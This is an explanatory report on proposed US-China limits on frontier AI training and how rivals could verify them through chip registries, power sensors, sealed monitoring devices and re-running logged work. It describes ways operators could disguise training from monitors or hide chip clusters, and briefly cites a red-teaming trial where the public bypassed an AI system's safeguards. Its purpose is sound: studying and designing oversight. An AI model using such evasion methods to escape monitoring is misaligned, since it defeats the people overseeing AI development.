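Any state could join. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

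Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to bring in everyone else, but to keep the group of decision-makers small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other states may find this hard to accept, because the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. Taiwan poses a particular problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues would copy the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections.

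### The caps on training

The draft's limits count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run:

| Operations | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | Banned |
| More than 10²², but below the bans | The developer submits its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an agreed list. |
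| Less than 10²² | No restriction |

These caps are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main cap. People could keep using those models but couldn't upgrade them much. The technical body could permit larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University similarly warned in December 2026 that companies may not know in advance which model will cross a limit, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Developers can at least calculate beforehand how many operations a training run will use.

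### Gathering the chips

How long a run takes to reach a cap depends on the number of chips. Scher and colleagues measure chips in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 100,000 | Less than 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

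The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Few individuals own more, since 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it into a declared facility and give the technical body a list of these clusters. The party would then update the list every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

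The deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. In one appendix, they don't expect owners to register clusters of 16 chips until the second year.

The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem for the agreement. A company running a permitted chatbot in a large data centre could exceed the main cap in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Gathering the chips also makes them easier for a rival to disable. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because it discourages cheating, but each side would be giving the other a list of targets. The agreement would probably have to include a conditional pledge not to attack declared sites.

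### Banning research

The draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and into the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues regard the ban as regrettable but necessary, because the number of operations developers need to reach a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the main cap would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations does now. To keep capabilities level, the Council would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could perform in three days.

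### A staged start

The political will for all this doesn't exist, as Scher and colleagues admit. They describe one possible path towards it:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance.
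3. They negotiate the caps and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it.

The United States and China have taken a few steps that belong to the first two stages, such as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the plan for an incident channel.

Advance notice of training runs would be an easy next step, but without a cap it could make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know how close the race is often take more risks.

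### When would the limits end?

The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades, until researchers have a track record of several years in solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. They suggest further conditions for ending the halt, such as strong controls on misuse.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, argues that states will want to know how the limits end before they accept them. The earlier treaties that Finke examined, on nuclear weapons, warships and the climate, explain how a party may leave, but none specifies what success would look like.

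Parties can agree on a limit without agreeing on its purpose, and they may then disagree about when to lift it. Suppose one government mainly fears rogue AI and another fears mass unemployment. If researchers learned to control AI, the first would want to lift the limit and the second would not. If the agreement was meant to prevent war, learning to control AI would not be enough reason to end it, because an AGI that faithfully obeyed its owner might frighten a rival state more than one that nobody could control. The parties would also need some assurance that neither would pull far ahead once the limit was lifted.

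Above all, Finke wants a condition for relaxing the cap to reflect the actual risk. It should also respect sovereignty, be easy to check and have some precedent. No condition does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. A period without accidents is weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident. Tests can also mislead. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a single trick that got past an AI system's safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

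Finke recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. Scher and colleagues recommend twelve months' notice.

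A short term makes an agreement easier to sign but worse at preventing war. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the last months preparing. A state that expected to lose the new race would then again have a motive to attack, with the expiry date as its deadline. Extending the limits automatically unless both leading powers agreed to end them would be safer, though fewer states would sign.

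### Slowing down without stopping

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. They asked a government because any company that slowed down alone would lose out, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter does not specify what pace would be too fast or who would decide, which probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign.

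Amodei has since made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. Its principles for legislation include a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models, and an authority could extend the wait. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic has already delayed its own next model by at least six weeks to add security measures.

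Unlike a compute cap, the waiting period would leave developers free to train models of any size. People and older models could continue the research during the wait, so progress would slow only by as much as the newest model would have sped it up. If only American developers had to wait, they would lose part of their lead. At worst, they would lose 90 days with each new model, and a seven-month lead would run out during the third wait. A joint rule would avoid this, but a company's internal use of a model is harder for a rival to observe than a large training run.

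### Licences, shared centres and a joint project

The Millennium Project's survey of late 2023 asked participants to rate five models for governing AGI. The shares are those who rated each model's effectiveness high or very high:

| Model | Share |
| --- | --- |
| A body of governments, companies and others, which works with a system of narrow AIs that carry out its rules | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency, with some tasks for other UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% |
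| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns, like the internet | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for all parties | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

These figures are weak evidence that any model would work. The Millennium Project recruited participants through its own network, and only 229 of the 338 who signed in answered any questions. Even a random sample of 229 people who all rated every model would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the order of the models means little. The participants were also guessing about institutions that don't exist, and they answered before the events of 2026.

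Under the UN model, each government would license an AGI developer only after an independent audit and proof from the developer that its system was safe. The UN agency would certify each government's licensing procedure. Licensing could prevent careless releases, but it would not cover military systems, and it would not limit how powerful a licensed AGI became or how quickly a country built one.

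Supervised centres with equal access would do more to prevent war, because every party could gain new capabilities at about the same time. But the United States, which has by far the most computing power, would give up the most. The parties would also have to agree where to put the centres, since a host government could seize one in a crisis. Scher and colleagues mention placing important equipment in third countries, where the other parties could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

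A joint project would go further by replacing the competing developers with a single international one. Finke expects that it could put more of its effort into safety because it would have no rivals, provided that everyone else stayed under the cap. It would also need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states, and if it succeeded it could become more powerful than some of its members. Finke, like Scher and colleagues, treats such a project as one possible condition for relaxing the cap. Putting the cap first seems right, since two governments that can't yet agree on what counts as an AI incident are unlikely to build an AGI together.

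### Four objections to a cap

China's most likely objection is that a cap would freeze the American lead. Chinese experts quoted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) see both sides of the American debate about slowing down as ways to contain China. The objection has merit, because under the draft American companies would keep their better models and their larger stock of chips. But the lead would stop growing, and that matters more for preventing war than its present size. The draft would also approve chip sales between parties by default, so Chinese companies could buy, for monitored use, chips that American export controls now deny them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, so Washington may well object that it favours China.

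A more technical objection is that algorithms will improve until the cap is too high. The research ban is meant to prevent this, and it might work on large companies, since the leading ones employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a few people with ordinary computers would be much harder to find, and one good idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of normal progress.

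AI models that do research are probably a greater threat to the cap. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once models could, an agreement would also have to control how people ran them. In December 2026, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI systems that help build their successors. The draft therefore probably also needs an article on the use of existing models, perhaps similar to Amodei's waiting period.

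A cap would also delay benefits, including new medicines. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, that research on specific applications could continue, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. This reply is convincing to someone who puts the risk near 10%, but a government that thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller would see mostly drawbacks in a cap.

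Governments could abuse the powers they would need to enforce a cap, which include tracking chips, monitoring computing and interviewing researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues answer that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, and that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That is a good argument against leaving the matter to companies, but a government could still use the ban to silence critics among its own researchers. The draft's protections for whistleblowers, which include asylum abroad, would help only those who could leave the country.

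### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

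His administration does restrict individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may go further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to try to pass an AI bill and the White House to respond coolly. Such a law would slow only companies within reach of American law.

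In September, China's foreign ministry responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying it saw no reason for a pause, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development* reports that analysts at the research firm Omdia think Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage. Amodei's September essay gave Beijing grounds for suspicion because he asked for both slower development and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. The ministry objected to the restrictions, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

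Beijing is more open to common rules for AI than to a common limit on the pace of development. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", but he would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed their original design limits. His position is fairly close to Amodei's concern about models that build their successors, so a joint limit on such systems may be easier to negotiate than a cap on all large training runs, although neither government has proposed one.

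## How could rivals check each other's chips and training runs?

Rivals could count each other's advanced chips, require that they stay in known buildings, and check what they compute. Inspectors could start counting soon after an agreement. Finding out what the chips are doing without exposing a developer's secrets is much harder, and most of the technology for it still needs years of research. The biggest gap in these checks is undeclared chips, because in about two months 10,000 of them could perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required.

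### Why checks start with chips

Training a model takes algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are files that people can copy in seconds, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is trying to build its own supply chain, with SMIC making AI chips that Huawei designs, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

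Outsiders have already counted many of the chips. The research institute Epoch AI put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It located the buildings that hold about 15% of the total, but it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

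*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. A training run always needs chips, but it may not need one conspicuous building, because a developer can spread it over several sites.

### From factory to data centre

Take an Nvidia chip on its way to a data centre in Malaysia. Koopmanschap and Barten would track it from the factory to its rack, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add checks on production. With a few further records, the trail could look like this:

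| Stage | Evidence | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC makes the chip | Counts of silicon wafers | The factory used more wafers than the reported chips need |
| A packaging plant joins it to memory | Memory makers' sales | They sold more memory than the reported chips contain |
| A laboratory tests and registers it | Serial number; detailed scans of a few chips | A scanned chip differs from the agreed design |
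| A shipper takes it to Malaysia | Export licence, customs papers, sealed packaging | The package arrives open, or not at all |
| The data centre installs it | Inspectors' count, cameras, location signal | The chip is missing from its rack |
| Customers use it | Work logs, network traffic, power readings | The logged work doesn't explain the power use |
| The owner scraps it | The remains, with the serial number | A "scrapped" chip answers a location check |

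Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If there were only one altered device, the chance would be 0.1%, and one might be enough to steal a model. Random tests therefore protect much better against a large secret training run than against theft.

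The location signal works because nothing travels faster than light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart see that key as the main weakness, since anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry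 Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia already has a tool that can show which country a customer's chips are in (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). It has since promised to require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In November the Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but Congress had not passed it.

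A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The US rule of 16 November therefore requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). VOA reports that American suppliers also need permission to sell chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies the equivalent of more than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips.

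*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that governments could introduce checks on a chip's location, user and purpose within about a year, and that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. Under the American rules, the US government learns where American chips are, but China gets no information about the chips in Virginia or Texas. An agreement between rivals would require both to see the same registry.

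### Finding large data centres

A building with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night. It also needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an experiment in which a program examining satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Electricity records can help identify data centres, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock.

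Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that agencies can find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if the owner isn't trying to hide them. If the owner is hiding a site, agencies might miss one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. If every new chip went straight into the registry, agencies would mostly need to search only once, at the start of the agreement.

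### Six layers of checks

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The operator would declare its work, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. Inspectors would need to establish that the declared work really took place, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody had a hidden one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

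| Layer | What it contributes | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | The most detailed record of each chip's activity | Rivals may distrust the manufacturer, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running some of the work | A check that declared work explains all the activity | Needs a separate computing centre that both sides trust |
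| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden sites or false logs | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the other side's permission | Other countries can't easily check it |

The layers are largely independent, so someone who defeats one still has to defeat the rest. Baker and colleagues think any single layer could verify compliance if fully implemented. That seems optimistic for sensors and network taps, since inspectors can't attach them to chips they haven't found.

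The fourth layer depends heavily on how many people are involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if 20 do. A government could lower that chance further by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

### Re-running a sample of the work

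An operator could divide its log into segments and store the data needed to repeat each one. Inspectors would pick segments at random and have them rerun at a guarded computing centre. If the results differed by more than the small variations normal between runs, the log would be false.

The operator must not be able to rewrite the log after learning which segments the inspectors have chosen. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for this purpose. It would work as follows:

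1. The gateway sits on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world.
2. It computes a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal what the data says.
3. The inspectors receive only the hashes. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything the gateway sends them.
4. Later, the inspectors select some hashes at random. The operator sends the original data to the guarded centre, which checks that it matches and repeats the work.

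The gateway is meant to keep the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out of the building unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop the run itself. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Suppose 1% of the log's segments are false, and re-running a false segment always exposes it. If inspectors re-run 300 segments chosen at random, the chance that they find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. The log's length hardly affects this result unless the log is very short.

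But even a small share of a large data centre's computing is a lot of work. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at the 10²⁴-operation cap in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or only 0.08% of a year's work for 100,000 chips. If that share of the segments were false, 300 checks would have a 21% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,800 checks to raise the chance to 95%. This may still be practical, because 16 chips could re-run 3,800 segments in ten days if each segment were an hour of one chip's work.

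### Tests of power sensors in 2026

Re-running logged work shows whether it is genuine, but not whether the chips also did work that the operator left out of the log. Power readings might reveal such work, and inspectors can take them with their own meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways and tested a detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

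*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the electrical current a chip draws with a recording made during permitted work, and flags anything that doesn't match. The monitor found all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test involved one chip, a small model and no opponent who adapted to the monitor. The method also depended on an honest first recording. Accidentally leaving out some permitted work caused constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but if the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

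At one false alarm every 8.8 hours each, monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving oddly together, as chips would in a large training run.

A single meter for the whole building would avoid that problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power for the same result. These figures are encouraging, but none was measured at a real data centre.

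### Sealed devices on each chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would seal an AI chip and a small supervising processor in one enclosure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The processor would watch the instructions and data going to the chip and could report, for example, how many operations the chip had performed, without revealing the model or the data. Owners could update the processor's rules as the agreement changed.

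An agreement could use the device only to report, or also to make the chip refuse forbidden work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that the enclosure for a reporting device only needs to show signs of tampering, because inspectors can find them later. If the device also enforces rules, its enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can get around them. Enforcement would give more protection, but it would also make it possible to slow a country's economy remotely. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of this power. Even so, governments would probably accept reporting much sooner than enforcement.

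### How one layer covers another's gaps

Sensors and re-running work much better together than separately. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared format.

| What the inspectors have | Hidden work they can't rule out |
| --- | --- |
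| Power readings only, worst case | 116% |
| Power readings only, in a schedule the researchers tested | At least 41% |
| Power readings plus re-running declared work and other strict conditions | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The uncertainty is large because the same operation can use very different amounts of energy, and inspectors with only a meter don't know how much the declared work needed. If they repeat that work under the same conditions, they can measure the energy it uses and see how much of the metered total is left over.

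In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5.9% would still equal the work of nearly 6,000 chips. Network taps could narrow this gap because a large training run has to move huge amounts of data between chips. An engineer who noticed unexplained jobs on the schedule could narrow it further.

Inspectors looking for a hidden site would use different evidence. Chip registries might show that some chips had disappeared, satellite images might show a few suspicious buildings, and a builder or technician might know which one was the site. None of these clues proves much alone. Inspectors could then ask to visit, but this would depend on the agreement giving them a right to enter undeclared buildings.

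### The problem of 10,000 hidden chips

Suppose a state hides a cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. Together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The hidden cluster would perform that many in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

The 300 random checks would miss the hidden work because it would never appear in the log. The run could also start and finish between two of the draft agreement's 90-day updates. Investigations can be slow. The US government opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether the Singapore company Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.

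A model like GPT-4 would be far behind the frontier of late 2026, and 10,000 chips are about 0.05% of Epoch's world total. One cluster of that size probably wouldn't give its owner a decisive lead over rivals with millions of chips. It would be much more dangerous if everyone else obeyed a strict cap, or if the owner used it to improve a stolen model.

### What is ready

| Method | State of development | What researchers expect |
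| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and cameras | Common in nuclear agreements | Could start immediately, given access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Common in other fields | Little preparation |
| Checks on a chip's location and user | Nvidia has a location tool | About one year |
| Gateway that records hashes | Design | A few months to build a demonstration |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips, simulations of data centres | More research, especially against determined opponents |
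| One version of a flexHEG | Concept | Less than two years to design and test |
| Computing centre that both sides trust | Proposal | Must start early because it will take years |

Scher and Thiergart made the two-year estimate in November 2024, and added that engineers could then fit the device to existing chips. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) still described flexHEGs as conceptual. Estimates like this count from when someone funds the work. Scher and Thiergart expected the vast majority of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. They also think the three layers based on people could give some assurance fairly soon.

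Governments could start before all of this technology is ready, because inspectors with more access can do without some of it. They could live at the data centre, read the logs and watch the machines. That access would risk exposing the developer's secrets, so the earliest agreements would probably be the most intrusive. The simplest rule to check is that a group of chips must be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten would fall back on this rule wherever inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

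### Smaller clusters, better algorithms and more inference

Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could contribute to a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones. For declared sites, they suggest limiting the connection between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but would have only a slow link to everything else. A link of one megabyte a second, for example, could carry roughly 250,000 words or word fragments a second, but would take about 23 days to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters. Developers can compress updates, so the limit would need a wide margin.

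Better algorithms help the owner of a hidden cluster too. If the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, too few for satellites to find reliably. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors examine the training methods and data on declared chips for signs of forbidden research, but acknowledges that this can't stop a state from developing a better algorithm in a secret data centre and using it there.

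The distinction between training a model and running it (inference) is also becoming less useful. The power sensors in the 2026 tests are mostly designed to detect training. But in reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to improve their models, chips spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks. A finished model doing AI research would also be hard to recognize, because its power use could look like an ordinary chatbot's. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside a closely watched data centre, where inspectors could monitor every running copy. That would intrude on ordinary business much more than checking a few training runs would.

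### Trusting a rival's hardware

A monitoring device could be used for spying or sabotage, so each side will want to know who made it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having. Beijing would hardly accept an American device with access to every Chinese model, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese one. Publishing the design would help but might not be enough, since a public design can still contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public encryption standards.

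Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each side could supply its own supervising processor. Both processors would check the same activity, and the device would lock if their answers differed. A back door in one would be of little use without a matching one in the other. They think this might raise the cost of the security equipment from, say, 5% of a chip's price to 10%, which seems small for an agreement meant to prevent a war. But a fault in either processor could also stop the chip, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure. The gateway by Cankaya and colleagues avoids part of the problem because it contains no processor that both sides have to trust.

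Joint research would be easier to start with than joint manufacture, and neither government would have to accept a limit first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They could begin with a small cluster running harmless models. Each country's engineers would try to defeat the other's sensors, so both could learn which sensors worked without having to reveal a frontier model.

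## How could limits on military, cyber and information use be checked?

Governments could check some limits on AI use by watching from outside for the effects of a breach. They could rarely inspect the software, because an inspection thorough enough to find a violation would also show a rival how to defeat the weapon. They could fairly easily check after an incident whether a country had paused before automatic retaliation, but it would be very hard to check whether humans had approved its strikes.

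### Why counting chips isn't enough

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but using one may take very few. A trillion-parameter model's weights fit on a pocket-sized hard drive, and a drone's targeting software can run on a single small chip. The six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues propose cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months.

Inspectors can't tell what a model is used for just by finding it, because the same model can repair a hospital's software or plan an attack on it. An update can also make a drone autonomous, so an inspector who has examined one can't vouch for it even a day later.

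### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government gains more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019) argue that agreements fail when no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 60 if it cheats undetected, loses 20 if inspectors catch it, and spends 5 on the attempt. Cheating is worthwhile unless inspectors have at least a 69% chance of catching it. But every ten percentage points of detection also means revealing secrets worth 5 to the rival, which will break the agreement to exploit them once they are worth more than 30. The state therefore can't safely allow more than a 60% chance of detection, which is below the 69% needed, so no agreement is possible. If a different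 instrument revealed secrets worth only 4 per ten points, the state could allow up to 75%, and the two sides could agree on any level from 69% to 75%.

Coe and Vaynman find that rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing beyond whether each side was complying. With perfect monitoring, the honest side would be no worse off than without an agreement. The result depends on perfect monitoring, which is doubtful for software, but it suggests that better monitoring tools could matter more than better relations between rivals.

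Iraq, for example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the office that had hidden the programmes also guarded him. The CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

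Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, where checking compliance would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the minister in charge of the navy described its low military stocks.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at home. Negotiators of the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, found a narrower method, a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. It also helped that Soviet leaders had decided their generals objected to inspectors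 more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

### Telling military from civilian uses

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) grades 24 military technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

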